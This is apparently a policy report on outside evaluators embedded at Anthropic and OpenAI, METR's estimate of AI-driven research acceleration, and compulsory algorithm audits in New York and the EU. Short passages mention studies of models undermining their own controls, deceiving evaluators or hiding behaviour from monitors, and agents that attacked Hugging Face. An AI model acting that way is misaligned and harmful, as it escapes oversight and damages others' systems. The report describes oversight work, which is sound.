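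Anthropic's distinction is awkward because it gives the most freedom to METR, which takes no fee, and less to newcomers. These presumably include Accenture, whose AI business Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator. A commercial firm that wants more work from a client already has a reason to be gentle, and the client can soften the findings further if it has the right to approve the report. Training new evaluators in how the models work might justify checking their reports for errors, but it doesn't require the power to approve those reports.

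### Anthropic's terms and METR's approach

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, aiming to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news article, that six people from METR have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

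METR had published its own approach to risk assessment a day earlier. The two sets of terms largely agree, and METR's assessment of Anthropic's research that autumn was the first major test of them:

| Point | Anthropic's terms | METR's approach | What happened in the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of its own risk assessors | As much evidence as it can get | Internal data and interviews, but Anthropic could decline requests |
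| Money | Evaluators should hold no shares and not depend on the company | No payment from AI companies | No fee, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | No general veto for the company | METR published two documents |
| Secrets | Some material on safety and training stays private | Readers should know if redactions affected the findings | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, and METR disclosed this |

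METR had recently worked on much more restrictive terms. METR (2026) drafted the summary of its Claude Mythos 5.1 evaluation, published on 1 September. Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR signed off the version that appeared in Anthropic's document about the model. METR had relied mainly on benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one staff interview, along with ten business days of access to the model. An evaluator that can refuse to sign off has some protection against misleading edits, but readers can't tell which sentences the company changed, so a right to edit is much harder to police than a right to redact.

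Anthropic's terms also require evaluators to be operationally independent of the company. METR meets the financial condition, but a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its computers and with its models depends on the company in practice.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, so most of the work came before Anthropic announced the new terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their combined time equalled about two and a half people working full-time. That is about 28 weeks of one person's work, far more than most outside evaluators have had. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

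METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. The questions followed from its earlier reviews. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had objected that the company considered only whether AI could fully replace researchers and overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before that point.

Brinsa reports that METR received more access than it expected, including scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and the date on which each model became available to most employees. That date is valuable because a model can speed up research inside a company for months before the public hears of it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's own test results, although it could use interviews and several sources of data to look for inconsistencies.

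### What METR concluded

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a computer can grade. The team would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR found that this number had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score, and other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

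Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models. Only the first would necessarily weaken the finding.

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause of the acceleration, but was less certain about what had caused it. Factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest of these. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

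If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, that guess implies that AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and that the pace without it would be 1.2. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With METR's lower and upper figures of 1.3 and 3 for the new pace, the same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.1. These figures are rough and ignore any help that AI was already giving during the earlier period.

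Employees' impressions were much more dramatic. In informal polls on the company's Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait as long for a training run to finish.

METR was also worried about what might come next. It understood that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding back the company's progress, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

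### What readers could not check

Readers can examine the test scores, question the method and make their own estimate. They have much less evidence for judging the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence METR used to weigh the competing explanations. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

METR's table of available and missing evidence, along with notes in the text, covers every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, so readers can tell which arguments rest on hidden evidence. But METR acknowledged, in a phrase Brinsa quotes, that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even people who had seen all the evidence found the judgement difficult. METR's team disagreed among themselves, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

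Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

There are both safety and commercial arguments for withholding this information. Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, and publishing methods for faster research would speed it up. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

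Anthropic let METR publish an alarming conclusion, but this is a weaker test of its tolerance for bad news than it seems. When METR published the assessment, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could have been the largest such sale in history. News that its models were improving twice as fast might worry regulators but please investors. A finding that its safeguards didn't work would be a harder test, because it would please neither regulators nor investors.

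### The companion review of the August risk report

On the same day, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

The disagreement was partly about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that the speed-up was significant and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products and systems. But it did not believe that research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic had also become less confident in its assessment because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests.

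METR's main assessment compared Anthropic's present pace with its past pace, while Anthropic compared its present pace with what it would have been without AI. The calculation above shows that progress could be twice as fast as before even though AI contributed less than a factor of two. METR's headline figure therefore does not by itself refute the August report.

The private version of the report provides better grounds for criticism, because in it Anthropic allowed that the true factor might exceed two. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

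METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outside reviewer can catch this by comparing the public and private versions, which is probably the most useful thing METR did with the private report. But it came nearly three months after the public version, which is a long time if AI research is speeding up.

### OpenAI's four agreements

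OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for secure on-site work, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's written reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans two public reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

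METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this form of training, a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December checking whether OpenAI's own tests would detect problems such as deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. These disclosures usefully supplement a redaction statement, which covers only evidence the evaluator saw.

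Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for those researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and he is probably right. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but it is closer to a supplier than to an independent assessor.

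The three arrangements with the most published detail differ in important ways:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Conversations with staff | About fifteen interviews | Freely only with pre-approved employees | None in the listed terms |
| Unreleased models | Scores and internal data, no direct testing | Selected models and training versions | At least one, but no published results about it |
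| Company's power over the report | Can redact non-public information | Can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions of non-public information |
| Evaluator's right to explain cuts | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they affected the conclusions |

### How far OpenAI's terms fall short

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Other researchers made the same criticism of the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

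That rule could discourage the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from. Someone who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning would have to accept that the company will know about the conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

What Apollo learns in these conversations is also hard to publish, because Apollo can use it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction has some merit, since employees can be mistaken about matters outside their own work, and it is easier to hold a company to a formal statement than to an employee's informal remark. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know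 about the gap but might not learn what the employee had described.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is more serious, because an unreleased model ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in such a model, it could not publish that result. It would send the finding to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report and hears disputes about access and redactions. Transluce can therefore appeal above the managers it is assessing, but the committee is still part of the organisation under review.

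Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme clearly falls short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as meeting the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. Both claims can be true, since the accord commits OpenAI to much less than Altman promised. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

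The programme is still a pilot, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with broader and deeper access in early 2027. Critics can check whether that happens because the published terms are detailed. They could not do so from the word "embedded" alone, which can mean anything from six weeks with selected transcripts to nearly the access of a staff member.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and whom they know

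Both companies chose their own evaluators. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. This objection also undermines Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR's November documents show that an invited evaluator can publish unwelcome conclusions, but they don't show that it could stay if the company wanted it to leave.

METR also has close personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. The timing resolves the concern about the August report, but not about METR's new work at OpenAI, unless the investigator stays out of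 it.

Companies and safety officials point out that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier company are well placed to assess one. Excluding everyone with a friend or former colleague at Anthropic or OpenAI would leave few people who could interpret the evidence. Requiring evaluators to disclose such ties, and keeping them off assessments where the ties are close, would exclude fewer people, and accountants already work this way.

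The alternatives also have problems. Large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems, but for paying clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review one another's models. Reviewers would have the expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but no company would willingly show a competitor how it trains its models.

### Public evidence or private readers

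Amodei and Cotra disagree more fundamentally about what evaluators are for. Amodei's pledge emphasised verifying whether companies keep their commitments. Cotra thinks this is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove, and no company has made a set of public claims covering all the important questions. She wants outside evaluators to spend their time producing evidence, much as scientists do, and to publish as much of it as possible.

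Cotra argues that public evidence would let companies learn from one another. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so they study each other's papers and risk reports. These are rarely detailed enough for a researcher to repeat a safety method on another company's models. Public evidence could also help the industry agree on standards it does not yet have.

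Anthropic made its redactions for almost the opposite reason, because it did not want other developers to learn from the evidence. Both positions can be right about different material. A description of how a company trains a model to be honest would mainly help competitors make safer models, while data on what is speeding up research would mainly help them go faster. METR's November assessment dealt with what is speeding up research, so it was an especially hard case for Cotra's approach. Her argument should apply more easily to Apollo's and Transluce's work on alignment, where heavy redactions would be harder to defend.

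Where publishing a full report would do harm, someone else could still read it in confidence. A committee of the British House of Commons has tried to arrange this. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report, and the company declined on the grounds that publishing the removed material could speed up other developers. Byrne replied in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), that this argument applied to publication, not to confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee.

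Byrne is right that Anthropic's stated reason does not apply to a private reading. The company could fairly worry about leaks, or about similar requests from other parliaments. A secure reading room would address much of the worry about leaks. The committee would also need a technical adviser to help it understand evidence that METR's own staff interpreted differently, and it could appoint one Anthropic had not chosen. Byrne asked for the report by 11 December.

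## Surveys of auditors and the record of compulsory audits

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and knew the results would attract attention, so their conduct may not be typical. Surveys and compulsory audits cover dozens of auditors or companies at once and can therefore show how common a problem is, such as auditors lacking data or companies withholding bad results. But most of this evidence concerns hiring software and social media, where auditors look for discrimination or illegal content rather than AI agents that evade their developer's control.

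### A survey of people who audit algorithms

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or related to algorithm audits. They interviewed ten leaders in the field and received survey answers from 152 people, mostly in the United States. Only 56 of the 152 had taken part in an audit, and many of the others were researchers or campaigners.

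About 82% of respondents wanted the law to require disclosure of audit results, though they split almost evenly between disclosing everything and disclosing a few key figures. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven linked to any documentation and only four to results.

The gap is partly an artefact, because the 82% includes many people who have never audited anything, and an auditor who skips a link in a questionnaire may still have published something. However, several auditors explained that confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing. The survey also asked auditors directly what they needed and did not have:

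| Unmet need | Share of 43 auditors |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the company to fix problems by a set time | 65% |
| Power to require changes before the system goes into use | 53% |
| Reports of harm after the system went into use | 42% |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
| Ability to publish a report | 37% |
| Technical inputs to the system | 35% |
| The people who built or deployed the system | 23% |

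Two-fifths of these auditors lacked access even to the system's outputs, so they had less than black-box access. No auditor working inside a company reported lacking the necessary data or technical access, compared with 58% of contractors and 50% of auditors with no contract. Each of these groups had only 11 to 16 members, so one different answer would change a percentage by at least six points.

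Costanza-Chock and colleagues count any auditor that has a contract with the audited company as a second party. By that definition, METR's teams at Anthropic and OpenAI are second-party auditors even though they take no fee.

Auditors complained most often about what happens after the audit, and about 80% had recommended changes that the company never made. Reporting a defect to the company may not make the public any safer if nobody outside the company reads the report or can act on it.

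Auditors ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of audits as their biggest obstacles. Unsurprisingly, 95% of all respondents wanted the law to require audits, at least for high-stakes systems. Auditors, who would gain customers from such a law, were a minority of the sample.

Respondents were much less keen on regulating auditors, and ranked formal accreditation near the bottom of 13 possible reforms. The researchers still recommended formal evaluation of auditors and possibly accreditation. They were probably right, since only 7% of the auditors used a standard framework and set of tools, and clients have little basis for comparing custom methods.

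### Answers from three AI companies

For the July 2025 edition of its safety index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked developers about outside testing. The answers from OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI show how differently companies treated outside testers before the embedded programmes of 2026.

xAI had commissioned no independent tests of dangerous capabilities before releasing its model. Zhipu ticked "Yes", but explained that it intended to share its model with certain organisations and preferred not to name them. A reader can't check the independence of an unnamed evaluator, or even tell from that answer whether the tests had happened.

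OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes. Its answers concerned o3, a model it released in 2025:

- Access: at most, a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Nobody outside could read or change the model's weights or activations.
- Time: more than two weeks for the evaluator with the longest continuous access, but no more than three.
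- Volume: more queries than an ordinary customer, up to a cap.
- Payment: fees for some private consultants, which did not depend on their findings.
- Publication: freedom to publish tests of the released model, but a confidentiality agreement or prior approval for results from before release.

OpenAI also had the final say over which parts of an evaluator's report appeared in its system card, the document it publishes about a new model. Evaluators saw the company's summaries of their work in advance but could not require changes.

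Zhipu claimed more generous terms, with over three weeks of access and no limit on queries. It ticked four boxes about publication, including one stating that evaluators could publish without approval and another stating that they could publish after company review and possible redaction. Both could be true for different evaluators, but Zhipu did not explain which applied to whom.

Companies wrote these answers about themselves, and a multiple-choice form makes it easy to sound open, so the contracts would be better evidence. OpenAI's answers are still useful because they are specific enough to compare with its 2026 agreements, which give Apollo and Transluce the right to explain redactions.

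### New York City's law on hiring software

In July 2023, New York City became the first place to enforce a law requiring independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The audit is a simple calculation. For each sex and racial group, the auditor works out the share of applicants that the software selected, or scored above the median, and divides it by the share for the group with the highest share to get the impact ratio. A ratio below 0.8 would fail the four-fifths rule, the American guideline that pymetrics' auditors also used.

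The city's law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law was meant to push employers towards fairer tools through bad publicity and better-informed applicants. Illinois has since taken a more direct approach and, as of January 2026, prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

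New York's law also leaves much to the employer's judgement. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. One employer could therefore correctly conclude that it needs no audit, while another using the same software needs one. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, read the public comments on the draft rules and found that software vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil society groups had warned that this wording would let employers declare themselves exempt.

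### Searching 391 employers for an audit

Five months after the law took effect, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reported what a job applicant would find. The researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search the websites and job pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

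Only 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The students often gave up after clicking through more than a dozen pages. Employers had put the documents in website footers, FAQ pages and collections of other legal notices.

These figures can't show that employers broke the law en masse, because an employer without a published audit may have no tool that the law covers. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply.

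A job applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has a biased hiring tool, a fair one or none, so an employer with a bad result loses little by saying nothing. Dye's 1985 model describes a similar situation, in which investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and later took it down, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

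Companies have a financial reason to hide a bad audit result. The largest fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more. A published audit might become evidence against the company in such a case, so its lawyers could sensibly advise it to risk the fine.

Wright and colleagues suspected that employers were publishing mainly good results, because only nine of the 386 impact ratios they collected fell below 0.8. Auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. These observations conflict less than they seem to, because each report contains about 30 ratios on average and one low ratio is enough to suggest a problem. The nine low ratios could therefore come from as many as nine of the 13 reports. The auditors' accounts of unpublished reports are better evidence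 of selective publication than the ratios.

### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports by 11 auditors, covering 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, so some employers were willing to publish unflattering figures.

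But many of the reassuring figures were unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.90, but another 30 applicants did not state their sex.

| Assumption about the 30 missing applicants | Women's impact ratio |
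|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the auditors did | 0.90 |
| Half were women, and the tool rejected them all | 0.78 |
| All were women, and the tool rejected them all | 0.69 |
| All were women, and the tool selected them all | 1.15 |

Gerchick and colleagues made similar calculations for audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. If all the missing applicants could belong to any one group, the true impact ratio might be below 0.8 in 70% of cases. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%. Both figures assume that the tool rejected every missing applicant in the group, so they are worst cases, not estimates of how many tools discriminate. But they show that a published ratio above 0.8 is often weak evidence of fairness.

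Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few records. One auditor produced the scores with a random number generator. Random numbers favour no group on average, so that audit would probably have given a good result for any software. In another audit, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

The rules also allow employers to pool their records with those of other companies using the same software, because a small employer may not have enough applicants for a meaningful calculation. Reports on HireVue's tools from JetBlue, Pfizer and other employers contained identical results, which suggests they shared the same analysis. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer named on the report.

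The law requires only a summary of the audit, so the auditor or employer can leave out most of the evidence without redacting anything. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law also requires.

The public record also kept changing. Some employers or auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, even though the audits are supposed to be annual. The city had no central archive, so nobody could easily check what an employer had published the year before.

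### How the auditors got their data

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts working with the law in the second half of 2023. Not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk. The interviews still explain some of the gaps in the reports.

The city could impose duties on local employers but not on software vendors based elsewhere. Employers usually rent their software, so the vendor often held the data that the auditor needed. Vendors' worries about trade secrets and their nondisclosure agreements with employers hindered access. One auditor described having to be "aggressive with the vendor" to get the right data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules gave auditors little help, leaving them to decide how to gain access, what evidence to collect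 and how to interpret it.

Auditors could also produce a good result without falsifying anything. One said the guidance barely covered how to choose a sample, so an auditor acting in bad faith could select only the rows that made the client look good. Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed its applicants were half men and half women because the American population is. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules prohibit this.

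The law required auditors to have no financial stake in the employer or in the result, but the people doing the audits disagreed about what independence meant. Some early audits were done inside the employer, on the theory that another department counted as independent. Several auditors also sold advice on fixing the problems they found. Two interviewees thought an independent auditor should not give such advice. They declined to call themselves auditors and found that consulting paid better than audits alone. Two others noted that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

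A rule that covers only financial interest in the product does not address the pressure on an auditor who hopes to sell the client more advice. Consulting can still be useful, and one auditor argued that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit.

### A city agency that found one problem in 32

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. It initially relied on complaints, which was a poor choice because applicants can't easily see violations. An applicant would have to know that the employer used a tool, that the law covered it and that the required audit was missing.

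In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover the law's first two years. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits.

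Some of the 17 might prove lawful on closer inspection. But the reviewers read the same published documents, so secrecy can't explain the difference. A public report is much less useful if the official responsible for it doesn't know what to look for, and according to the Comptroller, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

DLA Piper reports that the department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The department also has more money and staff, a new research division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory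 of their hiring tools. These changes could make the law more effective, but over the previous two years employers had learned that ignoring it was fairly safe.

### Yearly audits of the largest online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids the problem of employers declaring themselves exempt, because the European Commission designates which platforms and search engines are "very large", meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess the risks its service poses to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and have an independent audit at least once a year.

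The platforms choose and pay their own auditors. Article 37 of the Act contains stricter rules than New York's law:

- The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must not do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.
- The platform must give it access to all relevant data and premises, and answer its questions.

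The auditor must explain anything it could not check. If it recommends changes, the platform has a month to report how it will carry them out or justify not doing so. Auditors in the 2022 survey most often lacked this kind of commitment. The Commission can also fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

These audits attract larger firms than New York's do. When Groves and colleagues did their research in 2023, the management consultancies offering audits under laws such as the Digital Services Act were not conducting any under Local Law 144. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field shaped largely by traditional auditors, the development of standards, share prices and venture capital.

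### Why almost every platform failed

Auditors examined 19 platforms and search engines in 2024, and every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Compact also reports that 19 of 23 received negative opinions in the second round, which appeared in late 2025.

These results show that paid auditors will criticise their clients, at least when the law gives them a list of duties to check. But they also make the platforms sound worse than the detailed findings do. KPMG (2026), an accounting firm, compared the conclusions in the two rounds:

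| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These percentages must refer to individual duties, since nearly every platform had a negative overall result. Under the EU's audit rules, one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If an auditor checks 40 duties and each independently has a 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.94⁴⁰, or about 92%. A platform gets the same overall opinion whether it breaks one minor rule or twenty, so readers have to look at the individual conclusions.

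The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% could mean that platforms fixed the problems. KPMG calls it a steady improvement, but it sells audits and so has some interest in showing that they work. Four platforms were also new in the second round, and auditors may have become more lenient. In Gujarat, re-checks made it possible to tell whether factories were cleaner or auditors were more lenient. The EU figures don't allow a similar check because they come from the auditors' own reports.

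Auditors did not always reach a conclusion. KPMG notes that open Commission investigations limited the overall conclusions. An auditor may understandably avoid ruling on a question the regulator is about to decide. But the Commission tends to investigate the most serious suspicions, so an auditor who stays silent about them leaves out the subjects readers most want to know about.

### X changes its auditor

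FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), was more critical than other auditors and reported unfavourable findings on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. X then hired BDO for the next audit. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) argues that X did this instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations.

X may have changed auditors for an ordinary reason, such as price, and one case does not show how often platforms punish a critical auditor. But other audit firms will have noticed the change, whatever X's motive was. Article 37 forbids a fee that depends on the result of an audit, but it does not stop a platform from dropping an auditor because of the result.

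The ten-year limit protects against an auditor growing too close to a platform, but it does not stop a platform from dismissing an auditor too soon. A fixed term of several years would offer more protection, as would a rule that the regulator must approve any early change, or a duty on the platform to publish the outgoing auditor's explanation.

### What platforms may remove from the public version

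Article 42 of the Act requires platforms to publish their risk assessment, the audit report and their response to the audit within three months of receiving the report. They may first remove information that is confidential to the company or its users, or that would, if published, create significant weaknesses in the security of the service, undermine public security or harm users.

The platform decides what meets these tests, but it must send the full version of the audit, with its reasons, to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where it is based. This is a considerable advantage over the voluntary arrangements in AI, under which Anthropic refused to show METR's full report to a British parliamentary committee.

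Sending regulators a full version helps the public only if somebody compares it with the published one. During a dispute about public access to a risk assessment report, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission whether it checks that a platform's redactions comply with Article 42(5). The Ombudsman also asked whether anyone monitors that platforms publish on time.

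The same inquiry pointed to another possible check. A member of the public can ask the Commission for its copy of a report under the EU's general rules on access to documents. The Commission must then assess for itself what should stay secret, and it may disagree with the platform. This is slow and depends on someone asking, but it gives outsiders a way to challenge a redaction, and readers of METR's reports on Anthropic have no equivalent.

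METR's readers are better off in another respect, because METR publishes its redaction statements, while Article 42 requires platforms to explain their redactions only to regulators.

### New York and the EU compared

| Point | New York's Local Law 144 | EU's Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | Largely the employer | The Commission |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The employer | The platform |
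| Independence rules | No financial stake in the employer or the result | Limits on other services, length of service and fees |
| Access | No duty on the vendor, which often holds the data | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions |
| What the public sees | A summary of the results | The audit report, after redactions |
| Who else receives the report | Nobody automatically | The Commission and the national regulator, in full |
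| Effect of a bad result | No duty to change or stop using the tool | A written response within a month, and possible fines |

The EU's law is stronger than New York's on nearly every point. It has also produced an almost complete set of reports, while researchers found New York audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. Some of the difference arises because the Commission can keep track of 23 platforms far more easily than a city department can watch thousands of employers. Frontier AI developers are also few, so a government could name the ones that need an audit.

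Another benefit of compulsory audits is that every auditor has to examine the same duties. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* uses the audit reports to compare how social networks let influencers label paid posts. The subject is narrow, but readers can see which networks do better. METR avoided inviting such comparisons in its Frontier Risk Report, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less need to avoid them.

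Both laws still let the audited company choose its auditor, and neither includes the random re-checks that accompanied more honest reporting in Gujarat. Adding re-checks would be easier in the EU, where regulators already receive the full reports and can demand the underlying data. Explaining redactions better to the public would be easier still, because platforms already have to give the Commission written reasons for them and could publish those reasons with the confidential information removed.

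## What laws and proposed standards require

Illinois will be the first American state to require frontier developers to undergo outside audits, starting in 2028. California and New York require them only to publish safety documents. The European Union combines a voluntary code with its own inspection powers, and a bill in Congress would have the federal government license private verifiers. These measures differ on who may audit, what the auditor must see, and what the company may redact before publication.

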